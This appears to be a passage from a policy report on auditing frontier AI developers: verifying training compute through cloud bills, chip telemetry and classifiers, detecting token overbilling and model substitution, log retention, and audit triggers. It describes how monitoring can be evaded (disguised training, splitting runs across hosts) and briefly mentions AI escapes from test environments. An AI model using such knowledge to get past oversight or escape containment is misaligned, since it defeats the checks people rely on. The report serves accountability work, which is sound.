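| Attestation of a large training job | Needs research and development | Must work securely across thousands of chips |
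| Training records that an auditor can replay | Needs research and development | Secure and efficient methods don't exist yet |

A contract written today should probably rely on billing records and telemetry, because the developer can't yet produce signed chip measurements. It could require those measurements once the chips support them.

### Who is renting the chips

Compute accounting adds up a customer's usage, so the provider has to know which accounts belong to the same customer. Two companies with the same owner might each rent too few chips to reach a threshold but exceed it together. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately own or control them.

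Heim and colleagues would focus on customers who can train the most advanced models, foreign or domestic. There are few enough of these customers that the provider can investigate each one thoroughly. Heim and colleagues cite the extra checks that banks run on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning a report on a company's real owners. The checks need to go beyond documents because AI is making convincing forgeries easier to produce. The cost of a proper investigation is negligible when a customer is about to spend tens of millions of dollars on chips.

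A cloud contract can include these checks even where no law requires them. The customer would name its ultimate owners, its affiliates and anyone it may resell the chips to, and would report any changes. The provider could then add up usage across all related accounts and compare the total with a threshold.

### Training split across several hosts

Combining a customer's accounts doesn't reveal work done on another company's chips. If the example developer used 10,000 chips for ten days at each of three providers, each provider would calculate a ceiling of about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold, although the combined ceiling would be 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers monitor the rate of computation as well as the total, so that they can identify a customer computing fast enough to cross the threshold within weeks, even if it leaves before doing so.

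They also argue that splitting a run across providers would be hard. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as its predecessor, so if a threshold is just above the largest existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. Few providers could host a share of that size. The argument is reasonable for the threshold they had in mind, the 10^26 operations in President Biden's executive order. It is much weaker for the EU's 10^25, because a developer could divide a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP between two hosts.

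Using several sites is not suspicious in itself, and a contract that treated any use of a second host as evidence of cheating would soon be unworkable. O'Gara and colleagues report strong interest among developers in training one model across several smaller clusters at separate sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

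If the developer has authorised its hosts to report to one auditor, it could also give each training run an identifier, so that the auditor can add up that run's hours across hosts. The hosts wouldn't need to learn about each other's business, which avoids some of the commercial and competition-law problems of cloud providers exchanging customer data directly.

### Undeclared runs and distant data centres

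If a developer fails to declare a run on chips that the auditor already monitors, the bill or a sensor may reveal it. A run at a site the developer never mentioned is much harder to find, because no cloud provider in the contract has a record of it and the records of the declared sites can be accurate without revealing it.

Outside evidence may reveal the site, since the example run would draw about 10 megawatts continuously and a large data centre gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Records of chip sales could show that a developer owns more chips than it declared. An inspector could then visit the building. But none of this shows what the chips computed, since other work, such as weather simulations, also needs a lot of power. As of April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power-based methods mistake other work for training.

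If the site is abroad, a regulator may be unable to inspect it or compel its owner to answer. Heim and colleagues suggest agreements between allied governments, under which a cloud provider would report to the customer's home government. They also discuss making access to advanced chips conditional on joining such a scheme. Both would take a lot of diplomacy, and strict rules in one country could drive customers to another.

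A private contract can cover a data centre in another country even if the customer's regulator has no authority there. The developer can promise to train only at listed sites, give notice before adding one and make sure that each site's owner admits the auditor. Local secrecy or security laws may still block access. The developer should have to check for such laws before it moves the work, and the customer should be able to treat a site that its auditor can't enter as unverified.

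### When the cloud provider is also the developer

Most of these checks assume that the cloud provider has no reason to protect the developer, which isn't true when a company trains models in its own data centres. Heim and colleagues warn that close commercial partners could also have strong incentives to agree on false figures, because both benefit from rapid progress in AI.

They suggest extending the rules to in-house computing, direct inspections by regulators, protection for whistleblowers, and rules to keep the cloud business sufficiently independent of the AI business. Financial regulators face a similar problem with banks and the companies that own them.

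When a company trains on its own chips, the most useful records to require in a contract would be those from outside the company, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings and the chip manufacturer's delivery records. They can't show how many operations a training run used, but they make it harder to conceal a large block of chips. External sensors are also more useful in this case than at an independent provider, because the company being checked can alter its own telemetry. It would be inconsistent to require sensors for a small developer that rents chips but accept a spreadsheet from a company that owns 100,000.

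### The privacy objection

Cloud customers expect the provider not to look at their work, and many would object to any monitoring beyond what billing requires. The provider may also compete with some of them in AI, and detailed measurements could help it learn how they train their models. A government might also demand the data for purposes unrelated to AI safety.

Rahman and Tajdari reply that their nine readings contain no code, training data or weights, and that none of these is needed to tell whether a chip is training. Heim and colleagues add that providers already collect much of this information to bill customers and keep their machines running. They would let the provider keep the records and inform a regulator only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

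This answers only part of the objection. Measurements can reveal more than they seem to, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge this about data from inside each machine. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design, its weights and users' text. An external sensor that takes millions of samples a second could therefore expose sensitive information without ever reading a file.

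Reducing the number of samples by a factor of 256 had little effect on the classifier's accuracy, so a contract could limit the risk by capping the sampling rate at the lowest level that still detects training. It could also require the auditor to delete the raw signal after analysis and forbid any other use of it. If the cloud provider competes with the developer, the measurements could go straight to the auditor.

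European privacy law may impose further limits, particularly where records identify individual employees. For a run on 10,000 chips, though, most of the necessary data concerns machines, and the provider can leave out personal details. The privacy case against monitoring every small customer is much stronger, but the ceiling from the bill makes such monitoring unnecessary.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

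On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wanted more time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

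Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The post does acknowledge that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. False statements in such a document carry legal risk, so the delay is more likely to be real, but the filing doesn't establish the dates.

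The companies that host Anthropic's training could confirm some of the facts. Heim and colleagues named Amazon and Google as Anthropic's cloud partners in 2024. Any current host would know whether Anthropic had reserved a large block of chips for November and later moved the reservation to January. The host could also check whether a large group of connected chips began a long, steady job in the meantime.

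The host could infer much less from total usage. If it had rented 100,000 H100s to Anthropic for the six weeks, the chips could have performed at most about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is enough for a training run well above California's threshold, but Anthropic could instead have used the chips to answer customers' questions. The host would need telemetry and a reliable classifier to distinguish the two.

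Even a perfect classifier might show only that Anthropic was training something, not whether it was the next model or an update to an existing one. If Anthropic never reserved chips for November, the host would have no record of the original plan. If the company used its own data centre, a cloud host could not report on the work done there.

A related promise would be even harder to verify from outside. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, but would still allow safety research during that time. Both kinds of research may involve the same computation on the same chips, so an auditor would have to read project records and talk to the researchers to tell which kind was being done.

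Anthropic had offered outside access in general terms. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that in an earlier essay Amodei committed the company to giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that these evaluators could check whether a company follows the training practices it claims to. Evaluators with that access could compare the original schedule with the job logs, which would answer most of the questions a host can't.

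WPXI's account of the delay doesn't mention anyone outside Anthropic confirming the dates. It does describe a recent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. That review covered how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, so it isn't evidence that the delay took place, but it suggests that Anthropic could arrange a similar check of the delay.

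Security restrictions could complicate such a check. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei described highly restricted computing clusters, meant to make Anthropic's model designs harder to steal. Anthropic would have to let evaluators into those clusters, or at least let them watch an employee search the job logs.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" when Fortune (2026) asked about earlier, temporary slowdowns. For a delay like this one, Anthropic could have given an auditor its dated training plan before changing it, a definition of pretraining, and a list of every site with enough chips for it. Each host could then have told the auditor when any job above an agreed size began. The public would have needed only the auditor's confirmation of the dates, not the model's design or the location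 of the chips.

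## Checking what a model provider reports about use of its model

Sensors and billing records can show that a data centre is processing queries, but not who sent them, which model answered or whether someone was trying to write malware. Customers and regulators depend on the model provider for those facts. A provider's report on use usually makes claims about how many tokens it processed, which model answered, how much misuse it found and acted on, and how it uses the model itself. The report can be right about one of these and wrong about another, and each claim needs different evidence.

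| Claim | Who holds the evidence | What a customer could check | What an auditor could check | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | The provider; the customer has the invoice and the visible text | The arithmetic on its own bill | Billed tokens against the model's own probabilities | Totals, if it can demand the records |
| Which model answered | The provider | Whether answers resemble those of the advertised model | Saved answers, by re-running them on a trusted copy | The model and its host machines, under the EU's evaluation powers |
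| Misuse found and acted on | The provider, or the customer if it stores the logs | Alerts about its own accounts | Flagged cases, random samples and planted tests | Totals and methods |
| Internal use | The provider alone | Almost nothing | Internal logs, access lists and staff interviews | Risk summaries in California; elsewhere, what it can demand |

### Counting tokens

The simplest check, which needs no statistics, is for a customer to multiply the token counts on its bill by the published prices and compare the result with the charge. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-4o at ten gateways, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. Eight charged exactly what their own prices and counts implied, one charged 7.6% too much, and another charged 62.8% too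 much.

A bill can pass this check and still be wrong, because the provider supplies the token counts and could inflate them, as in the "Morocco" example. Models occasionally build a word from unusual pieces, so one reported count that differs from a count of the visible text isn't evidence of cheating, but a long run of high counts is.

Artola Velasco and colleagues turned this idea into a test. For each answer, the provider gives the auditor the sequence of tokens it billed for. The auditor also needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. Anyone can calculate these if the model's weights are public, but for a proprietary model the provider has to grant access.

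The auditor sends a randomly chosen prompt, receives an answer, and estimates how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that text. It makes this estimate by having the model write the text again several times while blocking every token that would change the wording, and weighting each version by how likely the model was to produce it without the blocking. The evidence from one answer, E, is the number of tokens billed minus this average. For an honest provider, E is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, but it averages zero.

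The auditor combines the evidence in a running score, M, which starts at 1:

new M = old M × (1 + λE)

The number λ limits how far one answer can move the score M. The auditor flags the provider if M ever exceeds 20. For one small Llama model from Meta, the researchers set λ to 0.07. If a provider added three tokens to every answer and nothing else varied, each answer would multiply M by 1.21, and M would pass 20 at the 16th answer. With one extra token per answer, M would pass 20 at the 45th answer.

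At most 5% of honest providers can ever be flagged, however long the audit lasts. The score works like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps betting that the provider overcharges. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair, so the gambler's average holding stays at one dollar. If more than 5% of such gamblers reached 20 dollars and stopped, the average would exceed one dollar, which is impossible as long as nobody can go into debt. The auditor must therefore keep λ small enough that the score can't become negative.

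This makes the test well suited to a contract, because the auditor can look at the score after every answer and stop at any point. With an ordinary significance test, an auditor who did that would accuse honest providers far more often than the stated 5%.

The experiments used simulated providers and three fairly small open models, with at most 100 prompts per audit. In 150 audits of an honest provider for each model, the test raised no false alarms. It flagged dishonest providers, which split one to three tokens per answer, within about 70 answers. Nobody seems to have tried the test on a commercial provider's real bills. The auditor can apply it to answers that customers saved earlier, so it may still catch a provider that stops overcharging when the audit begins. A contract should therefore let the customer receive and keep the billed token sequence as well as the total.

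Hidden reasoning is much harder to check. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the provider bills for all of it but shows the customer only a summary or nothing. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an audit based on evidence from the provider can't guarantee a correct bill for text the customer never sees.

### Genuine tokens that nobody needed

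A provider can also report every token correctly and still inflate the bill by making the model write more than it otherwise would. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a check for this that needs nothing from the provider. The auditor asks a question twice, the second time with a request for a longer answer. Normally the second answer is much longer. If the provider is already making the model write at length, the request adds little.

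An audit consists of 20 questions, each sent twice, with one of the two requests asking for a longer answer. A question scores two points if that request produces an answer no longer than the other, one point if the answer is up to 60% longer, and zero otherwise. The auditor adds the three highest scores and raises an alarm if the total is at least three. One strange answer cannot raise an alarm because each question scores at most two points.

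On four open models, the audit flagged honest services 0.02% of the time when the provider added no standing instructions. With harmless instructions, the average false alarm rate stayed below 2%, though it reached 7.3% for one model told to be a helpful assistant. The paper's headline detection figure of 85.1% is the average alarm rate across services that lengthened anywhere from none to all of their answers, so it isn't the chance of catching a given provider.

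The researchers then tested 15 commercial services and flagged seven. They didn't name the services or accuse any of them, because they couldn't see how any service was configured. All four services that advertised GPT-4o mini passed, but seven of the eleven that advertised other OpenAI models didn't. Some of those other models may respond less to a request for length than the open models the researchers used to set their thresholds. Putting the same questions to OpenAI's own service would help show whether this explains the results. For now, a flag is a reason to ask the provider about its standing instructions, but poor grounds for withholding payment.

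### Which model answered

A provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The strongest evidence of this comes from unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints, each offering one named model, at three services that sell access where the official provider doesn't. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to chosen questions with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% correctly through Google's official service, while the models sold under that name by the unofficial services answered about 37% correctly.

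Even so, a fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, because the method is probabilistic and an unstable service can produce bad answers from the right model. The three services were also chosen partly for their popularity, so the failure rate is weak evidence about other resellers and no evidence about official providers.

Lin and colleagues found a similar spread among their ten gateways. Their classifiers labelled 97% of answers from the official GPT-5 service as GPT-5. The share was 13% at one gateway and 97% at another.

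Substitution is harder to detect if the provider swaps models on only a fraction of requests. Honest providers also differ in settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and a test must not treat those differences as evidence of another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how unlikely each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for most differences in settings. It then counts the answers that still look unlikely, and the auditor compares that count with a threshold from honest runs under 16 to 19 configurations.

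With 200 requests per audit, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. When a cheaper or older model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one chip. The older method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) detected none of this partial substitution in the settings where the two were compared, when it had to allow for the same range of honest configurations.

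This is probably the best check available to a customer today, but it has two serious limits. The auditor must have the advertised model's weights, which rules out most leading proprietary models. The test also failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served from the developer's own platform. Doubling the requests to 400 didn't help.

The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with each test. A customer who ran the test every month at the worst of the 26 endpoints would have about a 58% chance of a false alarm within a year, if the tests were independent. After an alarm, a customer should repeat the test on fresh prompts before accusing anyone.

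Detecting that a model has changed costs much less than identifying the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and tracks the probabilities the service reports for it. The method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only if the provider reveals those probabilities. A contract that requires notice of model changes could also require access to them, so that the customer can check whether the notices are complete.

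### Re-running an answer afterwards

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can check the provider's output token by token, rather than only judging whether answers look typical. A model picks each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so someone with the same model, settings and seed can largely repeat the choices. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) did this and found that over 98% of tokens matched. The rest did not match because chips round numbers slightly differently. For each mismatch, the auditor measures how close the trusted copy came to choosing the provider's token.

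Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly distinguished honest service from a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits each, a common way to save money. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from different types of chip. Using the same chips and software as the provider solved this, so a contract should require the provider to record which chips and software it uses.

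The auditor doesn't have to re-run every request, because a change that affects all answers will appear in any sample. To detect occasional substitution, the auditor needs a larger sample. If the provider swaps models on 1% of requests, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none from the substitute model, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance.

Providers have their own reasons to want these checks, such as finding bugs. Karvonen and colleagues describe one at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

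A proprietary model would have to be re-run somewhere the provider trusts with the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes an isolated server that re-checks answers to guard against thieves smuggling the weights out in ordinary output. The same server would catch bugs and undeclared changes. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds an accumulating score like the one for token counts, so that the server can check after every response without a growing risk of false alarms. An auditor could supervise such a server without taking a copy of the model, but would still have to establish that the reference copy is the model named in the contract and that someone had kept the prompts, answers and seeds.

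### What misuse figures can tell an outsider

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on misuse they have stopped, such as fraud and influence campaigns, and Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans. The case reports help people defend against similar attacks, but they are less useful for judging the provider because it chooses which cases to publish.

The totals are also hard to interpret. If a provider bans 10,000 accounts in one quarter and 20,000 in the next, misuse may have doubled, or the provider may have improved its detection, gained users or broadened its rules. A rate would help, but the companies that Wan and colleagues scored didn't publish the usage statistics needed to calculate one.

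A contract could require the provider to report how many requests were screened, flagged, reviewed by a person and confirmed as misuse in each category, along with the action taken and the appeals that succeeded. An auditor could then check a sample of the confirmed cases against the underlying records.

Even accurate figures leave out misuse the provider missed, which the auditor can estimate by planting test cases. Suppose the auditor sends 200 prompts that clearly break the rules, from accounts the provider can't recognise, and the provider flags 150. If real misuse were equally easy to spot, 3,000 confirmed cases would suggest about 4,000 in total. Real offenders try harder to avoid detection, so the true number is probably higher. The provider has to authorise these tests in advance, or the auditor will be breaking the provider's terms of use.

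Unlike misuse, high-risk use is often legitimate. A provider may see thousands of requests to summarise medical notes without knowing whether a doctor reads the summaries or a hospital uses them to decide who gets a bed. The customer does know, so the provider's contract should require customers to declare specified high-risk applications, and gateways to pass on their own customers' declarations. The provider can report totals by application, and an auditor can check some of them with the customers concerned.

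### How long the logs last

Most of these checks need logs, and the leading providers increasingly compete on how little data they keep. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the two companies diverged in August. Anthropic had begun requiring businesses that wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention. OpenAI announced that it expected to serve its most advanced models safely without keeping customers' data.

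Providers keep logs because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Someone planning a cyberattack can divide it into questions that each look like ordinary research. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes looking for such patterns automatically while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI calls this Private Safety Processing. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details weren't public at the time.

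Anthropic followed with a similar plan in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the monitoring data in a cloud account that the customer controls and rolling the system out in phases from the autumn. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The table compares the two companies' terms for API customers. It draws on OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

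| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Prompts and answers not kept, with exceptions for some features and models |
| Zero retention | Needs OpenAI's approval | On request, for eligible features |
| Most advanced models | Zero retention remains available to eligible customers | 30 days for Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, unless Anthropic authorises otherwise |
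| Kept even under zero retention | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Flagged prompts and answers, for up to two years; data the law requires |
| Who sees alerts under the new scheme | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only category and severity | The customer; nobody at Anthropic reads them |

Customers should have the data retention period written into their contract, because published pages don't always agree. Anthropic's older page *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says data will be deleted within 30 days, which is different from not keeping it at all.

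If a customer uses Anthropic's newest models through Amazon's or Google's cloud platform, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reviews content only for models whose developer requires human review. An audit clause in a contract with Anthropic alone might therefore not give the customer access to the logs.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everyone's prompts

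Deleting prompts protects people in a way that promises can't, because nobody can steal a deleted prompt, no court can order the provider to hand it over, and no employee can read it. A hospital or law firm may be unwilling to use the model without that protection. But if the provider deletes prompts after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in June to check a misuse report for March will find only the cases the provider flagged at the time, because the records of any it missed will have been deleted.

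The mildest compromise is for the provider to count requests, tokens and alerts as they occur, then delete the text and keep only aggregate counts. OpenAI's scheme would already give the provider the category and severity of each alert, which is enough for a quarterly table. The counts reveal little about individuals as long as the provider withholds those for very small groups. But once the text is deleted, nobody can check whether the software sorted the requests correctly, so the auditor should test it with planted cases while it is running.

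Another option is to let an auditor who is bound by confidentiality read a random sample of requests before they are deleted. This can detect common problems but is likely to miss rare ones. An auditor who reads 3,000 unflagged requests and finds no misuse can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. For a provider with 100 million requests a month, there could still be up to about 100,000 cases a month. Most of the sample should therefore come from requests that the software found borderline, with a smaller random sample of the rest. Customers would have to agree to this in advance, and those with zero retention may well refuse.

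Tamper-evident logs help an auditor detect whether someone altered the records before the audit. For each request, the provider computes a short digital fingerprint of the record and enters it in a log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. If the record later changes, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the log. Mixing random data into each fingerprint keeps outsiders from discovering a short prompt by guessing.

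In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind for bills that pass through a gateway. The gateway and the model provider both sign a record whenever a request changes hands, and the auditor matches every accepted request to exactly one entry on the bill. This catches a gateway that charges twice for one request and leaves out another, which checking each record separately would miss. In tests on five models, the system processed 94% to 107% as many requests as an ordinary service and added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted frauds.

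The speed matters because providers will resist anything that slows their service. But the guarantee covers only requests for which someone kept a signed record. A fingerprint also can't recover a deleted prompt or show that a record was true when the provider made it.

Fingerprints seem most useful when the customer stores the logged text and the provider keeps only its fingerprint. In a dispute, the customer shows the auditor the text, and the auditor checks it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has edited it. The auditor could also check token counts or re-run answers, provided that the saved record includes the billed tokens, the seed and the settings.

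The arrangement is much weaker when the customer is the one misusing the model. Under both new schemes, the detailed evidence of misuse may be in that customer's own cloud account. Fingerprints would show that the customer had deleted something, but not what. The provider's contract should require customers to keep flagged records for a fixed period and treat a missing record as a breach. A reasonable period would be two years, which is how long Anthropic may keep flagged content.

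### Use inside the provider

A provider's own use of its model doesn't appear on any customer's bill, so nearly all the evidence of that use is inside the company. The risk summaries that California requires don't have to say how much the company uses the model or for what. Public reports on misuse don't provide this information either, since the escapes from test environments that the EU asked about didn't begin with a customer's request.

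A useful report would list each model that staff or automated systems use, including unreleased ones, and when that use began. It would give the number of tokens used for each broad purpose, such as coding, research or testing. It would also describe any serious incidents and what the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) may change without a person's approval.

An auditor can check the reported volume of internal use by subtracting customers' and free users' tokens from the total. Suppose the provider's machines processed 100 trillion tokens in a month, including 60 trillion for paying customers and 25 trillion for free users. The remaining 15 trillion should match the reported internal use. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at about two operations per parameter for each token, that comes to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a third of the compute for the training run in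 the earlier example. Internal use that large should also appear in the records of which jobs ran on which chips.

The auditor should start from those chip records rather than the request log, because a model that only researchers use may run on a separate cluster that sends no data to the customer-facing system. Subtraction also can't show what the model was used for. A request to improve code looks much the same whether the code belongs to the company's website or to its next model, so the auditor would have to read a sample of requests and ask the engineers what they were for.

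Privacy is a weaker objection to auditing logs of the provider's own agents than to auditing customers' data. The provider wrote most of the prompts itself, and no customer's zero-retention agreement covers them. Trade secrets are a real concern, but the auditor can read the sample on the provider's premises. It would be reasonable to require a provider to keep full logs of its own agents' work for at least a year, even if it deletes customers' prompts immediately.

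## What should set off an audit

An auditor can't examine every log all the time, so a contract has to specify when an audit happens. The trigger can be a date, a random draw, a compute threshold, a discrepancy between two records, or an event such as a serious incident, a late report or an employee's complaint.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How the provider could dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
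| Calendar | Careless errors and poor record-keeping | Anything the provider can tidy up before a known date | Hardly at all, except over scope and timing |
| Random selection | Any kind of misreporting the records can reveal | Most individual cases, if audits are rare | By claiming that the draw wasn't random |
| Crossed threshold | Large models that the developer reports as large | Large models that it reports as small | By arguing about which computation counts |
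| Discrepancy | Work that appears in one record but not the other | False figures that agree; work missing from both records | By offering an innocent explanation, such as idle chips |
| Event | Problems that don't appear in the figures, such as an undeclared site | Anything that nobody notices or reports | By denying that an incident was serious or a complaint credible |

### Dates, thresholds and warning signs

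Some contracts let the buyer audit without giving a reason, which leaves the supplier little to dispute. Crown Commercial Service's *Core Terms* (2023), used for UK government purchasing, give buyers this right. They also require the supplier to provide an annual self-audit certificate, with a report that explains its method and how it chose its samples. A senior manager of the supplier can sign the certificate, so it is still the supplier's own account, but the buyer can see from the report how many training jobs were checked.

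The European Commission's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023), written for public bodies that buy high-risk AI systems, allow an audit once per calendar year or after any substantial modification. The second trigger suits a model that is trained continuously. The draft's list of technical documentation includes the computing resources used to develop and train the system, and the updated clauses (European Commission, 2025) keep this item. A public buyer using the 2023 draft could therefore ask for a compute figure and audit it under the same contract.

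If a threshold trigger relies on the developer's own figure, it gives the developer a reason to under-report. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model could avoid an audit by falsely reporting 9 × 10^24. It would be better to base the trigger on the cloud provider's record of rented hours. As calculated earlier, a customer needs at least 1.4 million H100-hours to reach the EU threshold, so the contract could allow an audit of any developer that rents more than that.

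Whether an event justifies an audit depends on how the contract words the trigger. The EU's standard clauses for data transfers (EUR-Lex) allow an audit if there are "indications of non-compliance", but don't define the phrase. They also require the recipient to answer the sender's enquiries promptly, so the sender can ask questions before it has grounds for an audit.

A company that licenses a university's patent reports its own sales and pays a share of them, so the university depends on the company's figures much as a customer depends on a compute report. A University of California plan (2023) lists warning signs such as missing reports, calculation errors, frequent revisions, frequent changes in who submits the report, complaints from third parties, and royalties just above or below the agreed minimum. The compute equivalent of that last sign would be a series of models all reported at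 just under 10^25 FLOP.

Revisions need more care as audit triggers in a compute contract. If the contract requires developers to correct their mistakes, treating every correction as suspicious would discourage them from doing so. A single revision shouldn't prompt questions, though a third revision of the same figure reasonably might.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a cloud provider uses the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built from chip measurements to check 1,000 jobs that customers declared as something other than training, and ten of them are actually training. The classifier detects 98.9% of training, so it flags about 10 of those jobs. It also wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 990, or about 30, so only about one in four flagged jobs is actually training.

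In the researchers' own test, over 97% of the alarms were right, but training made up 867 of the 1,404 runs. When training is rare, a much larger share of the same classifier's alarms are false.

| Undeclared training jobs per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 30.6 | 3% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25% |
| 100 | 98.9 | 27.5 | 78% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality. The classifier also does worse when customers disguise their training. If the ten customers disguised theirs so that the classifier caught it only 43% of the time, about four would set off an alarm, alongside the same 30 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eight would then be right, and most of the undeclared training would go unnoticed.

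The provider can raise the alarm threshold, but the parties will disagree about how far. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a low threshold that misses little, and a cloud provider to prefer one that seldom flags legitimate customers. The contract should therefore specify the threshold and who may change it.

Checking only large jobs helps more. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 jobs are above a size limit, including all ten undeclared training runs. The classifier would wrongly flag about one of the other 40, so roughly nine in ten flags would be correct. Customers could avoid the check by splitting a run into small jobs, so the provider should add up connected jobs and related accounts before applying the limit.

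A second test would also help, but only if its mistakes were largely independent of the first test's. Scientific computing that looks like training in the chip's own power readings may also look like training in readings from a sensor on the power cable. The customer's job log is a better second source because it can show what the job was for, although the customer could falsify it.

Because so many alarms are false, an alarm should lead first to questions, then to a check of records, and only then to an inspection. The University of California's plan for royalty audits follows this order and can start with a questionnaire. A desk audit, which compares documents without a full examination of the company's books, costs about $3,000, and about half of desk audits lead to a full audit at $40,000 to $60,000. Full audits of all 40 alarms would cost about $2 million, while desk audits of all 40,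 followed by full audits of half, would cost about $1.1 million. A compute audit may cost far more than a royalty audit, but it would still make sense to start with the cheaper step.

### Where to set the numbers

An audit trigger based on FLOP discrepancies can easily be too strict. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 30 days, a developer that assumes 35% utilisation reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If utilisation was 40%, the true total is 14% higher. A 10% trigger would start an audit of a developer whose report was well within the 30% margin the European Commission allows.

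Erben and colleagues point out that hardware-based and architecture-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so even a 30% trigger would be too strict for comparing them.

A tenfold trigger has the opposite problem. A developer could report any model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as just under the 10^25 threshold without triggering an audit. A twofold trigger seems a sensible compromise, but it would still allow this for models between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

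Chip-hours allow a much stricter trigger because they don't depend on utilisation. The developer and the cloud provider count the same chips over the same period, so a 10% gap needs an explanation. The explanation may be innocent. For example, the provider may bill for the hours the chips were reserved, while the developer lists only the hours they were in use.

For very large developers, though, even a small percentage can be a lot of compute. A company with 100,000 H100 chips has about 876 million chip-hours a year. If the contract ignored gaps of up to 5%, almost 44 million chip-hours could be missing, enough for about 6 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, or six times the EU threshold. The contract should therefore also set a fixed limit in chip-hours and apply whichever limit is smaller.

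### A ladder of responses

The figures in this ladder are illustrative. The ladder assumes that the developer lists excluded computation separately, so the developer's total hours should match the hours on the cloud bill.

| Step | What sets it off | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Questions | A report over 10 days late; hours more than 3% short of the bill; a classifier alarm; a reported total between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Explain in writing, supply measured utilisation and preserve all records | 10 working days |
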